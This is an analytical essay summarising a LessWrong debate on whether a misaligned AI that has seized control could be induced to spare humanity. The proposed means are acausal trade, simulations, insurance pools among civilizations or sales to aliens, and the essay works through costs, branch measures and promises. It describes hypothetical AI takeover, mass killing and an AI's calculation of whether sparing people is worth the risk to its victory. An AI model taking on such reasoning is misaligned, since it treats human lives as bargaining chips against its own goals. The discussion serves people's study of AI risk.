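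This is a fair complaint about sincerity, but it does not make the warning false. If nobody trades with the AI to save humans and it has no other reason to spare them, the children die, regardless of what the person giving the warning would have done with a spare galaxy. A parent can also act on the warning without acausal trade, by helping to prevent the takeover.

Habryka preferred to say that everyone you know dies. He thought this rested on more conservative premises than a story about payments across the multiverse, and gave people a better idea of what they stood to lose. Greenblatt did not think it was accurate, and suggested a version of Christiano's statement that a takeover could well kill billions. Habryka objected that this was "completely the wrong magnitude". He said that a few billion deaths would undo a few decades of population growth, and that his attitude to AI would be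 hugely different if nothing more were at stake. He also said he had never met anyone outside the effective altruism movement who cared only about the welfare of people now alive. Greenblatt then added humanity's loss of control over its future to his wording.

| Who | Proposed wording | What it gets right | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka | "Literally everyone you know dies" | The loss could be total, and it would affect the listener personally | Any chance that the AI spares people; the loss of later generations |
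| Soares | AIs will kill us all, though aliens might pay for our brain-states | There may be exceptions | The chance that people stay alive on Earth |
| Matolcsi | There is a relatively big chance that your children die in an AI-related calamity | A takeover could be violent even if the AI spares the survivors | The loss of nearly all the reachable universe |
| Greenblatt, at first | A takeover would probably be a mistake even if it did not kill billions, and it has a high chance of killing them | The number of deaths is uncertain, and deaths are not the only harm | What the other harm is |
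| Greenblatt, amended | A takeover would end humanity's control over its future, with a high chance of killing billions | Humans lose control even if most of them live | The possibility that nobody survives |

Habryka's wording does not fit his reasons very well. He objected to counting deaths because the future matters much more, but "everyone you know" refers to people now alive, whom acausal trade might save. Greenblatt's amended sentence expresses Habryka's main concern more directly.

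Habryka also objected to the phrase "the AI will leave you alone". He expected a victorious AI to take apart and remake everything people know, perhaps trading with other humans elsewhere as it did so. He added that "dying" might not mean much in a world where an AI can rebuild brains from scratch. That is a good reason to avoid both reassuring people and telling them they will die.

Greenblatt was less sure that most people share Habryka's concern with scale. He doubted that people would typically consider it extremely bad if an AI eventually left humans in control of the solar system and took everything else. He thought a misaligned takeover was worse than human extinction from something like a pandemic, because after a pandemic primates or other close relatives would very likely evolve into a new civilization, and he felt better about that civilization than about AIs.

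Soares objected to reassurances that rely on an unusual idea of survival. He did not think it was very honest to tell a parent that they won't really die on the grounds that someone with the same genes and childhood, whose history split from theirs many years ago, will wake up in a simulation and learn that aliens rescued them. The objection is a good one, but Matolcsi mainly hoped that the AI would leave people physically alive on Earth.

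In June 2025, Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people who worry about AI should state their real concern plainly, especially to politicians. A commenter agreed about speaking plainly but did not believe that everyone would die, and suggested saying that there is "a real threat model for existential risk" and that society should do more about it. This is easier to defend, but it gives a listener little idea of how bad things could get.

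Soares answered that LessWrong users easily get lost in questions like whether AI might go fine because we are all in a simulation. In the comments on *A case for courage*, he described an elected official who asks how bad things look and hears only uncertainty about whether the risk is closer to 25% or 90%. He recommended starting with the fact that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, which he called reckless and insane.

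Matolcsi and Greenblatt could probably say much the same without changing their views on acausal trade. Greenblatt's norms also allow it, since they apply to someone trying to refute an argument, and a short warning to a politician does not try to do that. The title of the book Soares was promoting at the time, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a stronger claim. One commenter who had pre-ordered the book didn't think the title was true.

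## Who would be able to pay for us

Matolcsi's plan works only if the branches where humans succeed together have enough resources to compensate the AIs in the branches where humans fail. Soares doubted from the beginning that they would. A commenter on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* suggested that unless alignment is completely impossible, the two kinds of branch should have roughly comparable weight, so they could trade. Soares thought this confused people's beliefs about the outcome with how the outcome varies between branches.

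### A 20% chance is not 20% of the branches

A 20% chance of survival can reflect uncertainty about facts that are the same in every branch. Soares guessed that such facts make the outcome "grossly overdetermined". For example, alignment may be easy enough for a civilization like ours to solve despite its blunders, or it may be far too hard for us. Someone who can't tell which is true might put the chance of survival at 50%, even though nearly every branch ends the same way.

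Many rich survivors would exist only if alignment is easy, and then almost nobody would need rescuing. If alignment is hard, almost everyone would need rescuing, but almost nobody could pay for it. The 20% chance of survival could come entirely from the possibility that alignment is easy, so it may not help people if alignment turns out to be hard.

Soares also worked out how few survivors would be too few. Let m be the measure of the surviving branches divided by the measure of the branches an AI controls, and let N be the number of stars within reach in each branch. Suppose the AI wants as much matter as possible and cares about each branch in proportion to its measure. If the survivors gave it everything they had, it would gain m × N stars for every star it gave up in its own branches. They can therefore buy one star for the losers only when

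m × N > 1, or m > 1/N.

With N at about 2⁷⁵, or 3.8 × 10²², m must be greater than 2⁻⁷⁵, which is roughly the measure of survivors if 75 even-odds quantum events must all turn out in humanity's favor for anyone to survive. The table extends the calculation to other cases, assuming every star has the Sun's mass and the survivors keep nothing for themselves.

| Even-odds events that must all go well | Measure of survivors | The most they could pay for each lost Earth |
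|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | 4 × 10¹⁹ stars |
| 33 | About 1 in 10 billion | 4 trillion stars |
| 75 | 3 × 10⁻²³ | One star |
| 93 | 1 × 10⁻²⁸ | Slightly more than the mass of the Earth |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | About four fifths of the mass of the Moon |

The 2022 post uses 2⁻⁷⁵ differently, to express how certain an AI must be that its jailer's decision did not depend on its own before it refuses her a star system. The number is the same because both uses compare one star with everything in reach. Soares later explained that 2⁻⁷⁵ was never an estimate of how many branches survive, but he did guess that when a group of people comes nowhere near solving alignment, the branches where those same people survive have far less measure than that.

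The distinction between credence and measure is sound, but an AI's response to it depends on what the AI knows. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* pointed out that an AI could not know in advance that humans would never have solved alignment. It would have to gather evidence, for instance about how intelligent humans are, and the simulators could require it to commit before then, while it has only a credence, as we do.

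Suppose an AI that has just taken over thinks there is a 20% chance that nearly all civilizations like ours succeed and an 80% chance that nearly all fail. Suppose also that each successful civilization would simulate one AI takeover. Counting the AIs that could be in its position then gives it a 20% credence that it is in a simulation, well above the 1/11 needed for Matolcsi's ten planets to outweigh the one it would give up. Somebody replied that superintelligences could take as long as they wanted to think before trading. This is a good answer for a mature AI that risks nothing by waiting, but Matolcsi's rule against testing is meant to make a young AI decide sooner.

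### Close relatives and distant cousins

How many branches survive also depends on when they split off from ours. The people in a branch that splits off shortly before the takeover are almost exactly the people who die here, and they would badly want to save us. But almost none of these branches survive, because there is so little time left for anything to go differently. Branches that split off much earlier are more likely to survive, but their people have less reason to care about us in particular and far more lost populations to consider. Soares argued that anyone hoping for rescue has to choose a point between these extremes, and that reducing one problem makes the other worse.

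Soares described the late branches as splitting off at the "last minute", which Matolcsi at first took to mean the last sixty seconds. Soares had deliberately left the timescale open. He didn't know whether the point of no return comes weeks, months or years before the end, but he was fairly sure it does not come decades before. Over fifty years, quantum events can change who is born, and 75 bits of luck would allow a lot of "population rerolls". He thought that by the time people hear self-replicating factories coming toward them, those particular people are almost certainly dead in every branch.

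People also disagree about who counts as the same person. Soares watched a friend toss a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat. When the friend lost, they mourned that a different person would eat it. Someone with that attitude can hardly expect to survive in a branch that split off years ago.

Matolcsi thought the relevant chance was that of a civilization roughly like ours solving alignment, counted perhaps from 200 years ago rather than from the present. Its people would only need to have been unsure how alignment would go, so that some of them made plans like his before they succeeded. He asked whether, if humanity's odds were one in a million forty years ago and are hopeless now, he should appeal only to people over forty.

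He also answered the point about lost populations. Survivors who split off early have many more lost branches to save, but many more surviving branches share the work, so each one's share depends only on the ratio of lost branches to surviving ones. If one branch in a million survives, each survivor has to save 999,999 others, whether they split off last year or two centuries ago. This seems right, as long as the survivors care about all the lost branches equally and use their resources only on branches that exist. Soares thought they would have trouble with both.

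### What one more researcher is worth

Matolcsi found it surprising that the outcome could be so settled even five years ahead. He suggested that a nuclear attack on Taiwan might stop chip development, while the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalize experiments that turn out to work. He also asked why Soares worked on AI safety at all. Quantum events determined that Soares was conceived rather than a less gifted sibling. Matolcsi argued that if all such events over the past fifty years change the odds of success by less than 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's life's work can't change them by more, and he would do more good by buying malaria bednets.

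Greenblatt estimated how much people in other branches would care about us. He assumed Soares was 35 and considered branches that split off 35 years earlier. Many people alive today are over 50, so they exist in those branches too, and they would care about other versions of themselves and their children. Greenblatt thought they would probably care at least a tenth as much as if the branches had not diverged.

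He then supposed that if Soares had never existed, the chance of a takeover would be higher by one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰). If the difference were much smaller, Soares might do better to work on something else. Since Soares's birth was sensitive to about one bit of quantum randomness, one bit can reduce the risk by at least 10⁻¹⁰. Seventy-five bits can presumably reduce it by more, and even 10⁻¹⁰ is nearly four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵.

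The argument can be adapted for branches that split off only ten years ago. Perhaps ten bits would be enough to change the weather, or which children are born, so that Soares avoids an illness and works for one extra week. If his career lasts twenty years, that week is about a thousandth of it, and lowers the risk by one in ten trillion. This is still billions of times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt also assumed there were more efficient ways to use the bits.

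Greenblatt admitted that the argument was a bit messy, because it averages over worlds where Soares turns out to be helpful and worlds where he doesn't. This is a serious gap. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity's position is close enough for one person to matter, and that Soares lowers the risk by one in two billion in that case and makes no difference otherwise. The average is one in ten billion, as Greenblatt assumed, but it doesn't show how many branches survive in the other 80% of cases, which are the ones where people need to be rescued.

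Soares's answer was similar. He said that people shouldn't give up on a world just because physics has already determined its fate, if they don't know what that fate is. He agreed that bits matter much more in some worlds he considered plausible, and said those worlds are the reason to work on the problem. For the worlds where Earth is doomed, his best guess was that saving us now would take more than 75 quantum bits, though he hadn't thought about this in detail and didn't consider it a crux.

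Greenblatt's argument makes it hard to believe that humanity's chances are negligible everywhere, but they could still be negligible wherever we need help. Greenblatt acknowledged that if only one branch in ten billion survives, this is "rough from a trade perspective". Such survivors could buy trillions of stars, but sparing Earth may involve a delay that costs the AI much more than the planet. If the AI loses a hundred-millionth of its universe, which was Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay, the survivors would have to pay a hundred times everything they own. At that price, about 27 unlikely events would rule out a trade, instead of 75.

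### The insurance pool

If human survivors can't pay, other species might. In what the debaters called an insurance pool, civilizations that succeed at alignment would pay misaligned AIs elsewhere to spare the civilizations that failed. Greenblatt's naive guess was that evolved life controls about 50% of resources. He expected evolved species to care a lot about not being exterminated, and many to be willing to pay a moderate amount to bail out others or insure themselves. Even if they controlled only a thousandth of all resources, he thought preventing the worst slaughter would take a fairly small share of what they had. He was predicting that people and aliens would probably pay, not arguing that humans should.

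Soares restated the proposal with numbers. Humans promise a millionth of their resources if they survive, and hope for a trillionth of a universe if they don't. Suppose only one member of the pool in a thousand survives, and the AI discounts their payment by another factor of a thousand because of distance, transaction costs and competing offers. The amount left for humans is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²,

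which is the trillionth they wanted. It is also the lowest of Christiano's estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing us.

Soares's main objection was that failures may be highly correlated. In many of the worlds where he expects humanity to die, dath ilan, a much more competent version of Earth in Yudkowsky's fiction, could handle alignment, but Earth is nowhere near handling it. Aliens who are as badly prepared as we are would fail too. Insuring ourselves with them would be little better than insuring ourselves with every human branch from the past 12,000 years.

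Suppose a thousand civilizations join an insurance pool and each has a 20% chance of succeeding at alignment. If their chances are independent, about 200 succeed and each has to rescue four others. If their outcomes depend entirely on how hard alignment is, and it is equally hard for all of them, there is a 20% chance that all succeed and none needs rescue, and an 80% chance that all fail and none can rescue the others.

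The May 2025 LessWrong post *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?* bears directly on this problem. Suppose there are two approaches to alignment, A and B, exactly one of them works everywhere, and everyone gives A a 60% chance of being that one. If all civilizations choose A, there is a 40% chance that none survives. If a random 1% choose B instead, some are certain to survive, and the expected share of civilizations that survive falls only from 60% to 59.8%. If B is the one that works, each survivor has 99 others to save. Even if each rescue took a hundred-millionth of a universe, saving all 99 would take only about a millionth of the survivor's resources.

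Randomizing could therefore be very valuable if rescue takes few resources. But each civilization that chose B would accept a lower chance of controlling its own future in order to help the others. Randomizing also helps only if at least one of the approaches available to Earth and civilizations like it works, and Soares fears that none does.

An insurance pool may also have trouble attracting members with resources to contribute. Soares suspected that a civilization competent enough to survive would know it was by the time it considered joining, and would have better uses for its resources than insuring hopeless cases. Matolcsi hoped that civilizations would commit earlier, while they were still ignorant of their own competence, and said he would emphasize this kind of contract more if he rewrote his post. Survivors could fulfill it by simulating civilizations even less prepared than their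 own. A real AI with incompetent makers would then have to consider that more competent humans might be simulating it.

He suggested doing the same with the size of the universe. If survivors simulated universes smaller than their own, an AI in a small universe might suspect that its simulators had far more to offer than anyone it could see. A commenter doubted that this would work exactly as described, because payers would need to offer more to save places with more measure. Matolcsi also noted that civilizations in the largest universe would have no selfish reason to keep paying once they discovered that nobody in a larger universe could rescue them.

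Another participant thought the aligned AI that humans might one day build would make the contract, because humans today can't make their decisions depend on those of aliens. That AI could choose to bargain as if it did not know certain logical facts, such as how hard alignment is, just as two people could agree to a bet on a digit of pi before calculating it. The bargain would then depend on humanity's chance of success before anyone learned those facts. On this view, the 2⁻⁷⁵ figure would not matter, because an AI in a world where humans were doomed could still trade with the aligned AI they would have built if alignment had been easier. This would overcome Soares's distinction between credence and measure, but only if other agents are willing to trade with one that turns out not to exist.

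Soares and Matolcsi also disagreed about whether humans would deserve any credit for a rescue. Matolcsi thought our willingness to pay is evidence that others are willing too, so our decision is partly responsible for the rescue. Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman save a woman and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi accepted the comparison if the rescuers come from dath ilan, but not if they are genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions should be fairly strongly correlated with ours.

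Even a pool that could pay might not keep anyone alive on Earth. Soares expected that distant members might run "rescue simulations" of the people who died rather than spend resources on a deal with a local AI. If that satisfied the insurers, the AI would have no reason to spare people. He also imagined an AI that learns humanity is insured and uses quantum coin tosses to give people a happy ending in only a tiny fraction of branches. The insurers could refuse to pay for so little, so this is a problem with a badly written contract more than with the pool.

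### Paying for people who never existed

Trade between branches also requires the survivors to pay the right AIs. One commenter worried that there are too many possible AIs to pay. If it takes 100 bits to specify a misaligned AI, the survivors would have to make 2¹⁰⁰ payments, more than they could make. Matolcsi replied that each surviving branch could spin a "quantum wheel" and pay only the AI that came up. An AI that takes over in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the lost branches would then be paid in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the surviving ones, so the small fraction would reduce what it gives up and what it receives equally.

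Soares objected that the survivors do not know which civilizations died, so they can only choose among those that plausibly might have existed. In his example, one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan and survives, while the others resemble Earth and do not. If the people of dath ilan had a list of the billion dead civilizations, they could toss 30 quantum coins to select one and spend a millionth of their resources on it. Each would get about 10⁻¹⁵ of a universe, or tens of millions of stars.

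He pictured the real ones as thin, wiggly curves on a disk. It is easy to choose a point on the disk and draw a plausible curve through it, but the point will almost never lie on a real curve. He also compared the problem to a box of gas that started out compressed into one corner and has been bouncing around for 13 billion years. Anyone can use the pressure and temperature to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles, but it is enormously harder to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backward.

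Entropy is a measure of this uncertainty, in bits. Each extra bit in the survivors' estimate halves the share of their payments that goes to civilizations that actually exist. If they have b bits more uncertainty than the real distribution, the most they can pay each real one is

N × m × 2⁻ᵇ stars.

If one branch in a billion survives and there are 50 extra bits, the payment is worth about a thirtieth of a star. Soares thought that even a mature superintelligence could easily be left with 1,000 extra bits, which would make the payment practically worthless.

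Matolcsi had trouble seeing how this applied to simulations. The survivors may simulate many AIs that never exist in any real branch, but a real AI doesn't know which AIs are real either. Suppose evolved life aligns its AI in half of all branches and, in each of those, runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. For every two branches, there is one real takeover and two simulated ones. An AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, how many eyes its makers have and the name of the person who built it. Matolcsi argued that each new fact is equally likely whether the AI is real or simulated, so the odds stay the same.

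Soares and another participant thought an ideal reasoner could do better by preferring simpler explanations. If the AI assumes it is in a real branch, it can explain its observations by specifying the laws of physics and a branch, but if it assumes it is in a simulation, it must also specify which of the many possible simulations it is in. Soares concluded that the AI would be overwhelmingly confident that it was real. Matolcsi replied that finding the right planet and server was no harder than finding Earth, and that the simulators could use real planets instead if necessary.

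### The bet and the concession

By this point, Matolcsi did not expect either of them to convince the other. He offered to bet $100 and let one or three judges they both trusted decide who was right, based on either the thread or a short summary. Soares agreed to stake the money. They were still working out the details in a private document when Soares changed his mind.

He reported in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that Matolcsi had convinced him of two points. The first was that the simulators don't need to guess which civilizations exist. They could look for a local species that was about to launch a misaligned AI and use that AI as their sample, which would be a product of real physics with no extra entropy. Local aliens may not exist, and hiding from them might take too many resources, but the argument only requires some worlds where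 they do exist and the simulators can hide from them using few resources.

The second point was that AIs should be willing to accept the offer even if most of the simulated ones would never have existed otherwise. Accepting gives an AI control of more resources on average, as long as it can't tell which kind it is and the two kinds don't want predictably different things. Soares wrote that his argument about simulators failing to concentrate on sufficiently real AIs was "straightforwardly incorrect".

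This was an important concession, since he had used the entropy argument to claim that even numerous and generous survivors could not pay for us. But he did not withdraw his claims that few branches survive, that failures are correlated, or that rival bidders might offer the AI more. Matolcsi thanked him and recommended that other people in seemingly endless debates propose a bet. He thought that having to write clear statements for judges had already made the discussion much more productive.

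A commenter thought Soares had conceded too much. The simulators' guesses include vast numbers of worlds that no simulator ever runs. An ideal reasoner in a world that matched one real branch and no simulation that anyone runs would correctly conclude that its world was real. The commenter acknowledged that this assumes a reasoner that knows all the logical facts and can tell a very good simulation from a perfect one. Real AIs can do neither, and the commenter wasn't sure the argument applied to them.

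The person who replied, more likely Soares than Matolcsi, largely accepted this but considered the point moot, because simulators could still use the trick on local aliens' AIs. The commenter's objection doesn't undo the concession, but it limits what simulators can achieve by inventing civilizations. It is also much weaker in the case of a young AI that must commit before it can do this kind of calculation.

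### Sale to nearby aliens

Soares still thought the proposal reduced to a simpler trade. Suppose simulators hide from an alien AI and give it two stars if it gives one of them to the species that created it. The simulators have given up two stars, and the AI and its creators have one each. The simulators could instead introduce themselves, buy the creators from the AI for one star and give the creators the other. Everyone ends up with the same number of stars, and no one has to deceive the AI with a simulation. If AIs can predict that buyers will do this, they have a reason to save copies of the species that created them.

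He had suggested in 2022 that aliens might buy human minds from the AI that killed us. After the concession, he thought this was the best way to picture all the schemes, because it draws attention to who is buying and why. Some aliens might buy us out of kindness or to honor an insurance contract, but others might have purposes we would find strange or unpleasant. He noted that people who say they would help species killed by their own AIs don't usually limit the offer to species that would have done the same for humans. He took this as a sign that our fate would depend largely on the buyers' whims, though he conceded that the share of aliens acting under a contract was larger than his earlier arguments implied.

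The comparison is right about the number of stars but leaves out what Matolcsi most wanted to buy, which was the physical survival of people on Earth. An AI that expects to sell copies of people can kill everyone as soon as it has scanned their brains. Simulators who reward AIs only for leaving people physically alive give it a reason to spare them. Buyers could also insist that people be kept alive, but they would have to make this known before they arrived, and Soares's version would then be much closer to Matolcsi's.

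A sale also requires buyers that the AI expects to meet. Matolcsi said he would still want survivors to run simulations of invented civilizations. If AIs knew such simulations were common, they would have a reason to spare their makers even after learning that no friendly aliens were within reach.

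## Whether the payment would be made and would cover the cost

Human survivors or aliens who want the AI to spare humanity have to offer it more than it would lose by doing so. The ten planets in Matolcsi's offer would easily make up for the loss of one, but he did not think one planet was necessarily all the AI would lose. The fastest way to start settling the universe may be to turn the entire Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that left people alone might have to start more slowly, and it would lose whatever moved out of reach in the meantime.

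### The price of a delay

Because space is expanding, each year some galaxies move too far away for anything leaving Earth to ever reach them. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region we can still influence the "affectable universe". It contains about 20 billion galaxies, so the yearly loss is roughly four of them. Matolcsi, relying on Ord, says three. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* gives a cruder argument for a similar figure. The cosmos is about 10 billion years old, so we shouldn't expect cosmological processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year.

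A delay could also let aliens take space the AI would otherwise have reached first. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding civilization is probably at least 100 million light-years away, because if such civilizations were more common, one would already have conquered Earth. He concludes that a year's delay would deprive the AI of at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach.

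Matolcsi's figure is a rough bound. If aliens set out from exactly 100 million light-years away in every direction, at the same time as the AI and at nearly the speed of light, the two sides would meet 50 million light-years from Earth. If the AI left a year later, the boundary would be half a light-year closer to Earth. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the AI would lose about 3 × 0.5 / 50,000,000, or three parts in 100 million. Matolcsi's figure is a little low for this case, but this doesn't affect his argument, because the figure is already ten times Christiano's highest estimate of what sparing us would cost.

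Matolcsi also thought the AI might lose much less. Before sending probes to distant galaxies, it would need to be sure it wouldn't lose control of them, and it may want to think through simulations and acausal trade. If that takes a long time anyway, it could leave people on Earth and build its first factories on Mars. One commenter suggested that the AI could take Earth apart immediately and compensate people later, by moving them to a space station and terraforming another planet after a few thousand years. That would avoid the delay, but it would not leave people alone.

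Another participant said that the AI would not have to give up Earth's share of sunlight until late. It could wait until it was able to run powerful simulations, work out whether the trade was real, and kill everyone if it was not. Someone replied that most of the burden comes from keeping people alive and happy before the AI is really smart.

Habryka thought the larger drawback of sparing people was the risk to the AI's victory. Leaving Earth intact for another year would give somebody more time to build a hostile AI, and an asteroid or some other accident could destroy the first AI in the meantime. He accepted that sparing people might require little sacrifice once victory was guaranteed, but he still thought it would require too much to be worthwhile.

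An AI that loses the conflict loses everything, so a one-in-a-million increase in that risk is as bad for it as giving up a millionth of the universe. That is 100 times Matolcsi's upper bound on the loss from a year's delay. Matolcsi replied that the takeover could be very violent, but that he didn't see why hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step. This is a good answer for an AI that already has firm control and can police people with little effort. For one that has only just won, the added risk would have to be below one in 100 million to matter less than the delay, and nobody in the exchange gave a reason to think it would be that low.

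### What each survivor would owe

Let s be the fraction of measure in which humans survive, and c the share of its universe that an AI loses by sparing them. The AIs control the remaining 1 − s, so together they lose c(1 − s). The survivors have to make this up from their own fraction, so the share of their resources they must give is at least

c(1 − s) / s.

As before, this assumes AIs that want as much matter as possible and weigh branches by their measure. If c is 10⁻⁸, Matolcsi's upper bound, and humanity survives in a tenth of the measure, the survivors owe 9 × 10⁻⁸ of what they have, less than a ten-millionth. If humanity survives in only a billionth, they owe ten times everything they have, and no trade is possible. The table adds Ord's figure for the expansion of space and the one-in-a-million risk used above.

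| Fraction of measure that survives | If the AI loses 1 part in 5 billion | If it loses 1 part in 100 million | If it loses 1 part in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.02% | 1% | Practically everything |
| 1 in a billion | 20% | Impossible | Impossible |

The survivors can pay only if s is at least about as large as c. As s rises above c, the share they owe falls quickly, so people who agree that humanity has a moderate chance of surviving in most branches have little reason to argue about whether it could pay.

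Matolcsi pointed out that humanity as a whole would not have to agree to the payment. If everyone now alive owned an equal share of the universe, 80 people would together own a hundred-millionth of it, which is enough for the payment when half the measure survives. When a tenth survives, the payment requires the full shares of 720 people, or 1% of the shares of 72,000. Matolcsi expected to need more than 80 people for this reason, and because he wanted to leave the AI a profit. Greenblatt proposed a generous profit, with the AI giving up less than a hundred-millionth of its universe and expecting to receive a millionth of a universe elsewhere.

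### Whether bigger is better

Soares doubted that survivors would want to make the trade. In the comments on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he asked what they would gain by giving up half their universe to paperclips in exchange for half a universe of "Fun", his word for whatever makes a future worth having. They could get the same amount of Fun by keeping that half and using it themselves. He also guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, since two people can have more fun together in one room than alone in separate rooms.

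One commenter replied that this was "astronomically wrong". They argued that two people are better off together than apart, but that a room of two trillion people is hardly better than two rooms of one trillion, because nobody can get to know that many people. They said a tiny fraction of the reachable universe would nearly satisfy their own values. They would gladly choose a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including themselves and their loved ones, over a 99% chance of human extinction and a 1% chance of any outcome, however good.

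Someone objected that people's lives matter even to those who will never meet them, and imagined a universe of two planets with one person on each and no spaceships. The objector would strongly prefer that the other person not be tortured for thousands of years, even if they could neither prevent it nor find out about it. The first commenter answered that someone can care about all strangers equally without caring twice as much about twice as many. They added that most people do little for strangers, and that even effective altruists tend to find reasons to keep some luxuries.

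The objection counts against the claim that only one's own experiences matter, but not against paying the AI. People in a lost branch are strangers whom the survivors will never meet, like the person on the other planet.

How much the survivors must care about those strangers can be worked out. Let v be the value they place on one saved Earth, as a fraction of the value they place on a whole reachable universe of their own. The trade saves Earth in 1 − s of the measure, so it gains them (1 − s)v. If every part of their universe is worth the same to them, paying costs them s × c(1 − s)/s, which is c(1 − s). They should make the trade when

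v > c.

The fraction that survives drops out of the comparison, although it still limits how much they can offer. Someone who values the rest of the future a thousand times as much as the people on Earth has a v of about one in a thousand, which is 100,000 times Matolcsi's upper bound for c. A total utilitarian, who sees Earth as one planet among more than 10²², has a v far below c and should refuse.

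Soares's guess about big universes changes this only a little. If the value of a universe grew with the square of its size, giving up a ten-millionth of it would reduce its value by two ten-millionths instead of one. The survivors would still accept if they cared about Earth for its own sake. His argument is much stronger against swapping half of one universe for half of another, which Matolcsi was not proposing.

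Matolcsi also argued that even if most survivors were total utilitarians, the people who wanted to save Earth could pay from their own share without asking the others. This would fail only if every such person had changed their mind, or if the others forbade them to use their resources that way. He thought such a future "doesn't sound very Glorious".

One commenter doubted that wanting to save each Earth was coherent. The commenter argued that someone who wants at least one Earth society to continue already has that in the surviving branches, while someone who wants as many as possible should create new ones and has no reason to stop at one per AI. A second commenter asked why the survivors wouldn't settle for an AI that killed everyone painlessly, and then simulate the same people themselves. Matolcsi conceded that the first commenter was probably right and said such arguments had made him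 more sympathetic to total utilitarianism. But the commonsense factions in his "moral parliament" still held far more than the one in a hundred million seats that they need, approximately, by the inequality above.

### Promises to a future self

Matolcsi worried that he might not want to pay once he was safe. In 2024 he was afraid that an AI would kill everyone he knew, so giving up a tiny part of the universe to prevent that seemed an obviously good deal. But he imagined being asked a million years later, with all his friends alive, to hand over "10 juicy planets" for a strange trade with a simulated AI. He wanted to commit in advance, which he described as his current self yelling at his future self to bail people out anyway. He feared that if he promised only to think it over, his future self would decide he had been a total utilitarian all along.

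One commenter advised Matolcsi to promise exactly that, because acausal trade might be dangerous in ways nobody yet understood. Another said he couldn't commit himself, since nothing he did today would bind him after superintelligence arrived. This commenter compared him to a child who yells at his future self to spend all his money on comic books and action figures, then ignores the demand as an adult. Matolcsi replied that a child who solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures, which is $10 for a billionaire, probably would keep the promise.

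The critic objected that a rich adult might buy the action figures because he thinks he may owe something to his childhood self, but people in the far future might not share that moral uncertainty. The critic also argued that money matters less to people as they get richer partly because they run out of useful things to buy. Future utilitarians who can turn every extra star into more of what they ultimately value would not run out, so a hundred-millionth of their resources would matter much more to them than the same fraction does to us.

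Someone else pointed out that a young AI wouldn't know whether the survivors would keep their word. It might still accept if it thought the chance was 50%. If only a fraction h of the surviving measure pays, those who pay must give c(1 − s)/(s × h). With one tenth of the measure surviving (s = 0.1) and c at 10⁻⁸, this is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ if h is one half and 9 × 10⁻⁶ if h is one hundredth. Broken promises therefore increase the amount that the people who keep theirs must give, but they need not prevent the trade.

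The dispute resembles a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveler stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Once in town, he is safe and would be better off keeping the money. Soares said that he would pay, because when he imagines refusing, he imagines that the driver foresaw the refusal and left him to die in the desert. He said his reason for paying was not an earlier commitment.

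Survivors who refuse to pay the AI would have survived anyway. The people who die are in other branches, so the survivors have a reason to pay only if they care about those people or choose as if they did not yet know which branch they were in. One participant in the thread cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason why a later self should do what would have been best from an earlier self's point of view. Another found it puzzling that an earlier self would want to overrule a later self who knows more about which world is real.

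Soares expected some civilizations to choose in the second way. He thought competent ones would probably look for branches where their own history went wrong and pay whoever could save them, because they would not treat their own branch as the only real one. This prediction is hard to reconcile with his 2022 guess that the trade would not be worth making, but he was describing civilizations that survive in most of their branches and pay a little for the few that fail. He fears that Earth fails in most of its branches.

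Another commenter thought a promise mattered only under narrow assumptions, because people who already care about other branches can pay when the time comes, and people who follow updateless decision theory will pay without having promised. Telling AIs in advance what the payment policy is likely to be would still be useful, because it would make the policy easier for them to predict.

After these exchanges, Matolcsi made a weaker promise. If humanity won and he lived to see it, and nobody had found a serious new reason against the plan, he would remember how frightening this period was, argue for paying, and spend a significant part of his own resources on it. He invited readers who were worried about AI but not strict utilitarians to make similar promises in the comments, so that a future AI would have more evidence that people were serious.

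### Rival offers

The survivors also have to offer more than anyone else who wants something from the AI. In Soares's example, an AI in another doomed branch offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer turns one planet into staples. If that AI's branch has more measure than the surviving humans' branch, its offer may be better than theirs.

Such an offer makes sense only for certain AIs. If the two branches have equal measure and both AIs want as much as possible, the staple maximizer would give up two planets of staples to get one. If the branches have different measures, one AI may profit from the exchange, but the other loses by the same amount. For both to gain, the staple maximizer must care less about its last planets than about its first ones, as Soares's wording suggests, or one AI must be better at making what the other wants.

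Humans can gain from trade because they care about Earth in particular. Matolcsi thought few distant AIs would have a similar reason to bid for it, since there is nothing here they want to protect. AIs could still trade with each other, perhaps by making objects that work as both paperclips and corkscrews, but they could do this on other planets.

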